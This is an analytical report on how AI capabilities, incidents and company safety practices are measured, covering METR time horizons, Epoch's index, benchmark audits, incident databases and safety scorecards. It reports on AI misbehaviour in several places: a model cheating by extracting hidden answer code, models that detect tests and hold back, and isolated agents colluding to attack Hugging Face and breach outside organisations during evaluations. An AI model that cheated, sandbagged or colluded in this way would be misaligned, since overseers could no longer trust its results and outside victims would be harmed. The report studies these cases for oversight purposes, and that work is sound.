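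Even people inside METR found it hard to predict how quickly capabilities would improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that METR published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this version adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

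These additions partly answer a complaint about the original tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that those tasks are so unlike real work that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. For example, a computer can score every task, and none involves dealing with other agents. He also objects that the human sample is small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had partly tested the first objection by rating their tasks for "messiness". Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. That is decent evidence about the trend within METR's tasks, though a computer could score even the messier half.

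Companies' internal figures offer another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time was therefore at or slightly below two to four hours, well short of the 12 hours METR had estimated for a model from February. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses this kind of data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

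He is probably right about the direction, but part of the gap may arise because the organisations based their hours on different groups of people. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers would need, its figures are closer to the times of METR's maintainers than to those of the contractors. A task that takes a contractor twelve hours could take someone who knows the project less than two and a half. A yearly report that gives a time horizon should state whose working time it is based on.

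### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does without human times and works out difficulty from the models' own scores. *Frontier Lag* describes benchmarks of five kinds: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (those a model carries out in several steps with tools), knowledge and writing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the index. It comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates at the same time. A common form of the equation is:

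expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

The following example estimates a model's score on a test it has never taken. If a is 1, an old model that scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one is 1 unit above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one. A new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. The new model is therefore 2 units better than the old one and 3 units above the easy benchmark, where it would be expected to score about 95%.

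These units have no natural size, so Epoch fixes two points on the scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, gives them as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A rise of 10 points equals half the distance between those two models. The method's main drawback is that such a rise has no meaning in terms of work, but the index can include benchmarks for which nobody has timed humans.

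Epoch estimates everything jointly, so adding a benchmark can also change the scores of models that nobody has retested. An annual report that compares this year's index with last year's should therefore take both values from the same download. Errors in the component benchmarks also affect the index, although one bad benchmark will distort it less than it would distort a headline figure based on that benchmark alone.

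The two measures may be more similar than they look. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability much as an index of this type would, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their results almost matched METR's published horizons. They conclude that METR's method may be measuring general ability on its tasks and expressing it in hours. If so, the chart would be a sound guide to which models are better and by roughly how much, but a weaker guide to what "12 hours" means.

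### Who runs the test, and who scores it

The same model can get very different results under different scoring rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with that setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
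|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates vary this widely because METR has few long tasks. Counting cheating as success leaves hardly any failures on the longest tasks, so there is little data to show where the success rate should fall. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

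The standard rule has a good argument behind it, since a model that gets the answer by cheating has not shown it can do the task. But the rule can understate ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. A compiler with room for one number should report 11.3 hours with the rule and the interval, and leave that figure out of any trend line.

The choice of harness can matter as much. In two runs by the ARC Prize Foundation on the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, which used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its working memory. The higher score may well be a better guide to what customers can get from the product, but only the lower one can be fairly compared with other companies' models and with the 0.50% score from March.

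As these cases show, an evaluation can be called independent because an outside body runs it, even if the developer controls what that body sees and publishes. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which the public does not get. In exchange, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. It also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

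Developers' own figures are still worth including. Only OpenAI could have counted how often agents finish its researchers' tasks, and the result was not especially flattering. But a company chooses which figures to release, so a report should at least label them as the company's own and avoid ranking them against results from outside tests.

Independent and developer-run tests share a growing weakness. Some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that holds back in a test would get too low a capability score, and no scoring formula would correct it.

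### Faults in the benchmarks

A report that copies a benchmark score also copies any error caused by faults in the test. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, tests whether models can fix real problems in public software projects. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the full set. At least 59.4% of these 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

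Stanford released the 2026 AI Index seven weeks later, on 13 April, according to S5 Labs (2026). Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) states in its first main finding that performance on SWE-bench Verified "rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year", but the finding includes no warning about the audit.

If the audit is right that 59.4% of 138 problems are faulty, then about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. A programmer who wrote correct fixes without knowing the tests would probably lose points on many of these. A score near 100% is therefore suspiciously high, and the simplest explanation is that models had seen some of the answers. METR's separate tasks show that coding ability improved a great deal over that year, but this benchmark cannot measure how much.

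FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The AI Index had used FrontierMath in its capability chapter two months earlier, so it must have used the old version. Its next edition will have to restart the series or rescore older models. If it adds new scores to the old chart without doing either, readers will mistake some of the correction's effect on scores for progress or decline.

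Neither fault was Stanford's. A team that compiles an index of dozens of benchmarks cannot audit them all, but it can record the version of each test, the date of the run and who ran it, and check for published audits before publication. It can also correct the web edition afterwards. Epoch's openness about such a high error rate is a reason to trust its benchmark more than one nobody has examined.

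### Method, access and delay

The AI Index and the International AI Safety Report draw mainly on other people's results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own tests.

| | Stanford AI Index | International AI Safety Report | AISI Frontier AI Trends Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Compiles benchmark scores and other data | Experts synthesise research | Tests models itself |
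| Access | Mostly published results | Published research, with comments from industry and civil society | Has tested over 30 models |
| Delay | April 2026 edition covers performance in 2025 | Yearly edition, with two updates in late 2025 | December 2025 report covers tests since November 2023 |
| Main weakness | Inherits faults in the tests | Depends on what researchers have published | Gives outsiders mainly aggregated results |

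Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* describes the AI Index's chapter as an overview of performance in 2025, so the chapter's evidence was three to fifteen months old on release day. That delay is reasonable for a historical record. The Index is the best of the three for looking up how a field changed, but a poor source for what the best model can do now.

The International AI Safety Report relies more on judgement. According to the UK government, the secretariat sent the first edition to civil society and industry leaders for review, and the chair and writers decided which comments to use. This process lets experts explain why a high benchmark score might not carry over to real work, which a table cannot show. But it takes time, on top of the time researchers needed to publish their studies.

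AISI has the most direct evidence. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It published the report on 18 December 2025, two years after testing began, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the report aggregates results to show broad trends. Aggregated results can help show whether models are getting better at cyberattacks, for example, but they give outsiders little help in checking the result for a particular model.

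The International AI Safety Report's team has tried to reduce the delay by publishing short interim updates. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, team members explain that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were new when the first edition appeared in January 2025 and became everyday tools within months. The first update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The second followed in November (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025), and the next full edition appeared in February 2026.

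Readers thus waited more than eight months for the first update and then got three publications in less than four months. A fixed schedule, or a rule that triggers an update when a major result changes, would have served them better. Still, updates of this kind give people a dated text to cite and argue about, which a live web page does not. Live pages can also have gaps. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that new models may wait some time for a measurement or never get one, because METR's staff have limited capacity.

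Faster publication cannot help with models that companies have not released. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported its findings on 5 November 2026. It found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version.

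## Recording incidents

Anyone compiling an annual report can draw on two large public databases of AI incidents. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, fills its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically from the news. Both publishers have to decide what counts as an incident, find reports, merge duplicates, classify the harm, name those responsible and correct mistakes. They do this so differently that the OECD monitor has recently logged about eleven times as many incidents a month as the AIID.

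### What counts as an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. AIID editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. A leak of staff data from a company's AI programme does not count if ordinary weak access controls caused it. A chatbot's wrong answer normally counts only if it had consequences, for example if a lawyer put an invented citation into a court filing.

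The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents from hazards. An incident leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of human rights. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss would therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but the AIID treats it as an incident if something outside the system prevented the harm. The AIID guide gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power.

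The AIID normally leaves out failures that stay inside a test. Some of the most serious cases of 2026 began as tests but reached real organisations, so this rule would not exclude them.

### Finding reports and merging duplicates

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, but few people do. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors apparently send in articles they happen to read, so the database's coverage depends heavily on the reading habits of a small group.

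The OECD monitor starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD reports about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, so it is unclear how many the monitor identifies.

News coverage creates many duplicates, because one death can lead to stories about a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement. AIID editors attach later stories to the original entry. The title of a May 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), gives the number of reports. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents at around that time, so an incident had about four reports on average. Editors may record both a long campaign and a single event within it, so a few events count twice.

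The OECD's monitor uses a language model to compare each new event with the ten most similar ones it contains. But it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They then separated individual cases from duplicates and general stories, such as a professional association's warning about chatbots.

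| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 |

For 2025, the OECD monitor had over six times as many entries as the AIID but half as many individual cases. This comparison covers only one topic, which is unusually prone to duplicates because the lawsuits last for years. Sean McGregor, who heads the organisation behind the AIID, also co-wrote the paper, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison. Even so, a compiler who reported the 77 as a number of victims would be badly wrong.

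### Severity, cause and responsibility

The AIID's bar for severity is low enough that a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. Each counts as much toward the yearly total as a cyberattack by hundreds of AI agents. The total can therefore rise while the worst harms become rarer, or vice versa.

The OECD monitor gives each event a severity level. A language model assigns this level from three news articles when the event enters the monitor, so the level reflects what reporters knew in the first few days. If someone injured in the event dies a month later, the event may keep its original level.

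The AI Incident Database uses both people and language models to classify incidents. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives two reasons for using language models: the number of reports could grow dramatically, and a model can apply a new set of categories to old incidents. Reclassifying old incidents is especially useful for a yearly report, which needs the same categories in every edition.

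To judge such classifications, researchers often have two coders label the same incidents and then calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 90% of incidents and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database into 9,001 incidents and had two of Anthropic's Claude models code them. The models agreed closely on the type of risk (κ = 0.88 to 0.90 over three runs). Two models from the same company may share mistakes, so the comparison with a human coder on 100 incidents is more reassuring (κ = 0.92). But all the coders worked from the same records and articles, so their agreement cannot reveal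 errors in the reporting.

Coders find it harder to agree on why something went wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports agreement of only 0.67, on a similar scale, about how the system had failed, and treats findings that depend on those labels as provisional. News articles usually describe the harm well and the cause poorly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse causes while developers keep the detailed records private.

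AIID entries list an "alleged" developer and deployer (whoever put the system to use), and Atherton and McGregor tell editors never to guess a company from its market share or the style of an output. This rule protects companies from false accusations, but a scam made with an unidentified tool is not recorded against any company. Atherton and McGregor add that a company may have many entries because it has many products. A scorecard that deducted points for each entry would partly penalise companies for being well known. The OECD's description of its fields mentions harm type, severity, country and affected groups, but not the developer.

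### Corrections

AIID entries can change long after publication. Editors add new reports, revise the names of those involved, and reclassify or remove an entry if the evidence that AI played a part is discredited. Stanford HAI charts the AIID's yearly totals in its AI Index and notes that the totals for past years also keep changing.

The latest year's total is especially likely to grow, because the AIID dates an incident by when it happened, where possible, rather than when it became public. The 2025 total will rise whenever somebody reveals an incident from that year. As with Epoch's index, a yearly report should therefore take every year's total from one download and print the download date.

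The OECD does not independently verify the news it collects for its incident monitor. In November 2024 it replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier events to match. Until it finishes, any long-term trend in the monitor may be partly due to the change of method.

### 362 in a year, 435 in a month

The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, or about 30 a month, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor averaged 326 a month over six months, and its highest monthly figure was 435, in January 2026.

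The formal definitions explain little of this gap. The AI Index's OECD chart leaves out hazards, while the AIID's totals include near misses, so the AIID's figures should be larger, if anything. How the two publishers apply their definitions matters more. AIID editors require a specific event in which AI helped to cause the harm, whereas the OECD's software, according to Mengesha and colleagues, often includes general stories about a type of harm.

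Automated collection widens the gap further. The OECD's software scans news in many languages every day, while each AIID entry depends on a submission and then on an editor. The OECD monitor therefore finds real incidents that the AIID misses, as well as more duplicates. Duplicates cannot explain the whole difference, because even after Allmendinger and colleagues screened and merged the records, 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents came from the OECD monitor alone.

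Stanford HAI observes that both databases show a sharp increase. Both rely mainly on press reports, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that incidents are rising. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, both counts will rise even if nothing else changes.

### Why neither count is a rate

A count of recorded incidents combines three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

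The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm is recorded. To work out the rate of harm, a compiler would need to know the other two. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile and still have more crashes in total because they drive many more miles.

Mengesha and colleagues attempted this separation for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations (60%) in 2024 and 4 million (33%) in 2025. Over the same period, matching entries rose sixfold in the AIID and nearly tenfold in the OECD monitor. Someone who saw only those entries might conclude that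 chatbots had become far more dangerous to talk to.

The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures about its own users to every chatbot, and other companies' products may respond quite differently. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they gave 59% weight to the conclusion that use had risen while harm per conversation fell, and 32% to no conclusion. The example is more useful for showing how counts can mislead than as a finding about chatbots.

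The share of harms recorded is also unlikely to stay constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, says that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect, which increases under-reporting, is probably larger. The number of recorded incidents also depends on staffing, since an AIID with twice as many editors could process more submissions even if no more incidents occurred.

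Some harms are rarely recorded. A shocking chatbot reply in English has a good chance of making the news, while a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages some postcodes in a poorer country does not. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks changes in the share of coverage given to each of 14 themes.

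Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when years are compared. That is right in principle, but press attention to AI has not been constant. The counts are useful as a minimum and as an index to individual cases, and a yearly report should present them that way.

### From event to disclosure

A database can record an incident only after somebody makes it public. Four cases from 2026 show how long this can take when a frontier developer holds the evidence.

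| Case | Began | Became public | Delay from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached outside organisations during evaluations | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Google evaluation breach | May | Confirmed about 19 September | About 16 to 20 weeks |
| OpenAI agents and a Medicare portal | 18 June | September | About 11 to 15 weeks |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days |

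FLI's Summer 2026 index, which has an indicator on major incidents, had a cut-off of 3 June. A report with that cut-off would miss all four, although the Anthropic and Google cases had already begun. Even a careful reading of public sources at the time could not have revealed them.

The exception is Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It disclosed the attack it suffered without waiting for the developer to do so. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports three victims in the Anthropic case, but the public learned of those breaches from Anthropic. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that compilers should look for statements from victims as well as developers.

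Disclosure can also be incomplete at first. Anthropic revealed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. A yearly report should therefore date a company's first count when including it.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that an incident may take days, weeks or months to reach a database, even after disclosure. Readers cannot always calculate the delay afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings, but for 865 of them they had no start date for the harm and used the date of the database record instead.

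Each edition could list the incidents that happened before the previous edition's cut-off but became public after it. This would work better than changing the publication date, since an earlier date would miss more incidents and a later one would still miss any disclosed after it. Readers could also see how much the last edition missed and whether some companies regularly disclose later than others.

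### What company records can add

Hugging Face could report that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that a large group of its own AI agents had probably done it, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

METR published its own investigation on 26 August. Using company records, it found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Journalists could not have obtained these figures from Hugging Face or from the visible damage.

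METR also concluded from the records that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The two motives would look much the same from outside, but they call for different remedies, because better protection of the answers would do little to stop agents from looking for the scoring system.

The conclusion about motive is less certain than the number of messages. Investigators have to infer motive from what agents wrote and did, and an agent's written reasoning may not match what drove its behaviour. METR also depended on the company under investigation for the records. OpenAI and the research group Redwood published reports on the same day, but all three reports relied on one company's records, so they are not independent sources. A compiler should still prefer METR's account to a database entry based on press coverage, and state whose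 records METR used.

### Legal duties to report

Three sets of rules require developers to tell the authorities about certain incidents. The public will see little of what they report.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
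| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | No required publication of individual reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | No required publication of individual reports |
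| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | National authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No required publication of individual reports |

Mengesha and colleagues describe the two state laws as narrow because they apply to only a few developers and only to the most serious events. California's definition, for example, covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face if it injured nobody.

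In the EU, the Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That deadline seems a better fit for such an attack. The rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, will matter less at first. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

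The deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred, so a developer that takes three months to notice a breach can still report on time. The delays in the 2026 cases therefore do not show that anyone broke a reporting rule, and shorter deadlines alone would not have eliminated them.

Companies' public filings to US investors do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues found that half of the 1,901 incidents they examined involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Only 1% led to a revision that mentioned the incident itself. Companies only have to disclose what matters to investors, which leaves out many harms to other people.

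California's yearly summary may prove the most useful of these sources for an outside report, even though it omits names. If the state counted more qualifying incidents than the press had found, compilers would have their first official evidence of how incomplete the public record is.

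## Gathering evidence on companies' safety practice

Incident records cover failures that became public. Graded scorecards also assess what companies do to prevent harm, most of which outsiders cannot see. Publishers must choose which companies and practices to assess, then find evidence without inside access.

### Which companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) picked the nine companies in its Summer 2026 index by model ranking, continued investment and region. It used the Arena leaderboard, whose team also supplied older rankings. These helped FLI distinguish companies with a lasting place at the frontier from those with a single strong model.

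Selection rules like this tend to need exceptions. FLI kept DeepSeek for one more edition despite its low ranking because of its investment in research. DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the selection date. FLI disclosed the exception, which makes it easier to defend, but the choice of companies still affects the results. DeepSeek and Mistral, the only European company included, both failed, so a list drawn purely from the leaderboard might have had fewer failing companies.

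The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) depends more on companies' cooperation. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on themselves. The team also scored six that did not: Anthropic and xAI because they were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image models. Among the companies that did not take part, one replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer and another that its team was too busy.

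Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple all declined to take part, but only Anthropic received a score. A company that expects to do badly can therefore hope to go unscored by refusing, unless the team thinks it too important to omit. FLI avoids this problem by grading every company it selects, whether or not the company cooperates.

### Which practices

FLI's 37 indicators fall into six domains.

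| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; major incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities; safety research |
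| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions given to models; lobbying on safety laws |

FLI carried over 35 of these indicators from its winter edition and added two, on major incidents and military use. One older indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which overlaps with FLI's own campaigning.

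FLI looked for indicators for which evidence existed and on which companies differed meaningfully. This is practical, but it can reduce validity, the degree to which an indicator measures what its publisher claims. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend on preventing theft of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so FLI looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company could test its model's hacking ability well and still protect its weights badly.

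The current harms domain has a similar gap. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, and one of FLI's reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI agrees that the domain probably understates harm, because effects such as AI-associated psychosis or damage to education are hard to measure and to attribute to one company. It advises readers to treat benchmark results as a minimum.

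The FMTI's 100 indicators are narrower. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it. A typical indicator is whether the developer discloses the energy used in the final training run. Missing information is easier to interpret in the FMTI because it measures disclosure, so a company that has published nothing about its energy use does not meet that indicator. When FLI finds nothing about a company's safety testing, the company may have done no tests, or it may have done them without disclosing them.

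### Desk research and a survey

FLI's staff gathered public material, including system cards and testimony, up to the cut-off of 3 June 2026, and tried to search the same way for every company. They preferred companies' own documents but relied on journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. They had help on whistleblowing policies from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people in the industry who want to report risks.

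The staff then arranged the evidence by indicator and company into grading sheets for the expert panel. FLI publishes the full sheets, with links, so readers can see what the reviewers saw. The sheets also explain China's regulatory system, because reviewers used to American and European companies might otherwise misread what Chinese companies do and don't publish.

On 20 April, FLI emailed the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing policies. Others cover outside testing and the companies' internal use of their models. The new edition also includes questions about each outside evaluator's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company.

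Companies publish little on these subjects. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, while Meta and Google DeepMind shared details through the survey or had published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of models, and it finished the testing only "after some period of broad internal use".

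The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the ranking. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer because they have less to hide, or answering may give reviewers more to credit. The ranking alone cannot show which explanation is right. However, Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba did not and scored 0.87, which suggests that answering by itself does little to raise a score. xAI stopped answering this year and fell from fourth to seventh, but reviewers had many other reasons to lower its score, including reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

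FLI cannot verify these answers or any other company claim, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

### Reports written by the companies

The FMTI team gives a cooperating company four weeks, and up to two more on request, to write a report that addresses each of the 100 indicators. These reports add new evidence to what was already public. In 2024, companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

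For the six companies that wrote no report in 2025, Wan and colleagues searched websites, code repositories, system cards, papers and regulatory filings. They also built an AI agent to search the same kinds of sources separately, and they compared its results with their own by hand. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. It did better than the team for five of the six companies and equally well for Alibaba.

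The agent was best at finding facts scattered across many pages, such as usage policies and product documentation. People did better on data and computing power, where the answer is usually deep inside a few long documents. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and spotting it often took an expert. It ran on a model from Anthropic, one of the six companies assessed. This could have biased the results in Anthropic's favour, although the separate human search limits that risk.

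In the same comparison, specialists who spent weeks searching by hand still missed something relevant on about one indicator in eight. Not every missed fact would have changed a score, but publishers that search only by hand should expect gaps of this size and give companies a chance to fill them.

The FMTI team sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that had not taken part. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average of about 41. Some of the gain probably came from facts the team had missed, and some from companies disclosing more once they saw what would earn a point. FLI does not mention such a round when describing its method. Adding one would catch errors, but it would take time and give companies more opportunities to lobby.

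### Documents and practice

These methods may reward companies for what they write instead of what they do. FLI's own reviewers judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. The mismatch was greatest at Meta, which had a reasonable policy on paper but was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

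The same examples help answer the objection. FLI has separate indicators for how much of a whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out on current models, and FLI gives no credit there for promises. Documents are also useful when companies fail to follow them, because a written rule lets others show that the company broke it.

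This reply works well for companies that journalists and former employees watch closely, but much less well for others. FLI reports that reviewers disagreed about how to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. A lack of reports could mean that a company treats its staff well, that the local press does not cover it, or that employees are afraid to talk.

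The problem affects findings about the leaders too. FLI states that no company ran human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the AI's help than without it. But FLI can establish only that it found no disclosed trial. A scorecard could avoid the confusion by marking "no evidence found" separately from "evidence of poor practice", even if both earn a low grade.

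### EleutherAI's critique of the FMTI

After the first FMTI came out in 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open language models, published a detailed critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Its four writers disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the assessed models, or belonged to institutions that had. BLOOM-Z came from BigScience, a research collaboration that had made openness one of its main aims.

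Part of the critique was about plain errors. The FMTI team had marked BLOOM-Z down for not reporting who owned the computers used to build it, but the model's research paper included this. The team had also marked it down for missing details about its data, but BigScience had documented them and linked to them from the model's main page. EleutherAI published its own corrected score of 85% for BLOOM-Z.

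A more serious complaint was that the index judged research models as if they were commercial services. One question asked what share of applications fell into each market sector, and another how many people the model affected. A company that runs a model on its own servers can find this out, but someone who releases a model for download cannot do so without spying on users. EleutherAI counted more than ten questions that did not apply to BLOOM-Z or to any research model released under a permissive licence.

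EleutherAI also argued that the index rewarded the wrong things. By its count, releasing the model weights and the training data earned only 3 points out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48% although the company had revealed almost nothing about how it made the model. EleutherAI called the scoring "a mostly pay-to-win game" because a large company could improve its score by hiring people to write documents that matched the checklist, which a small research group could not do.

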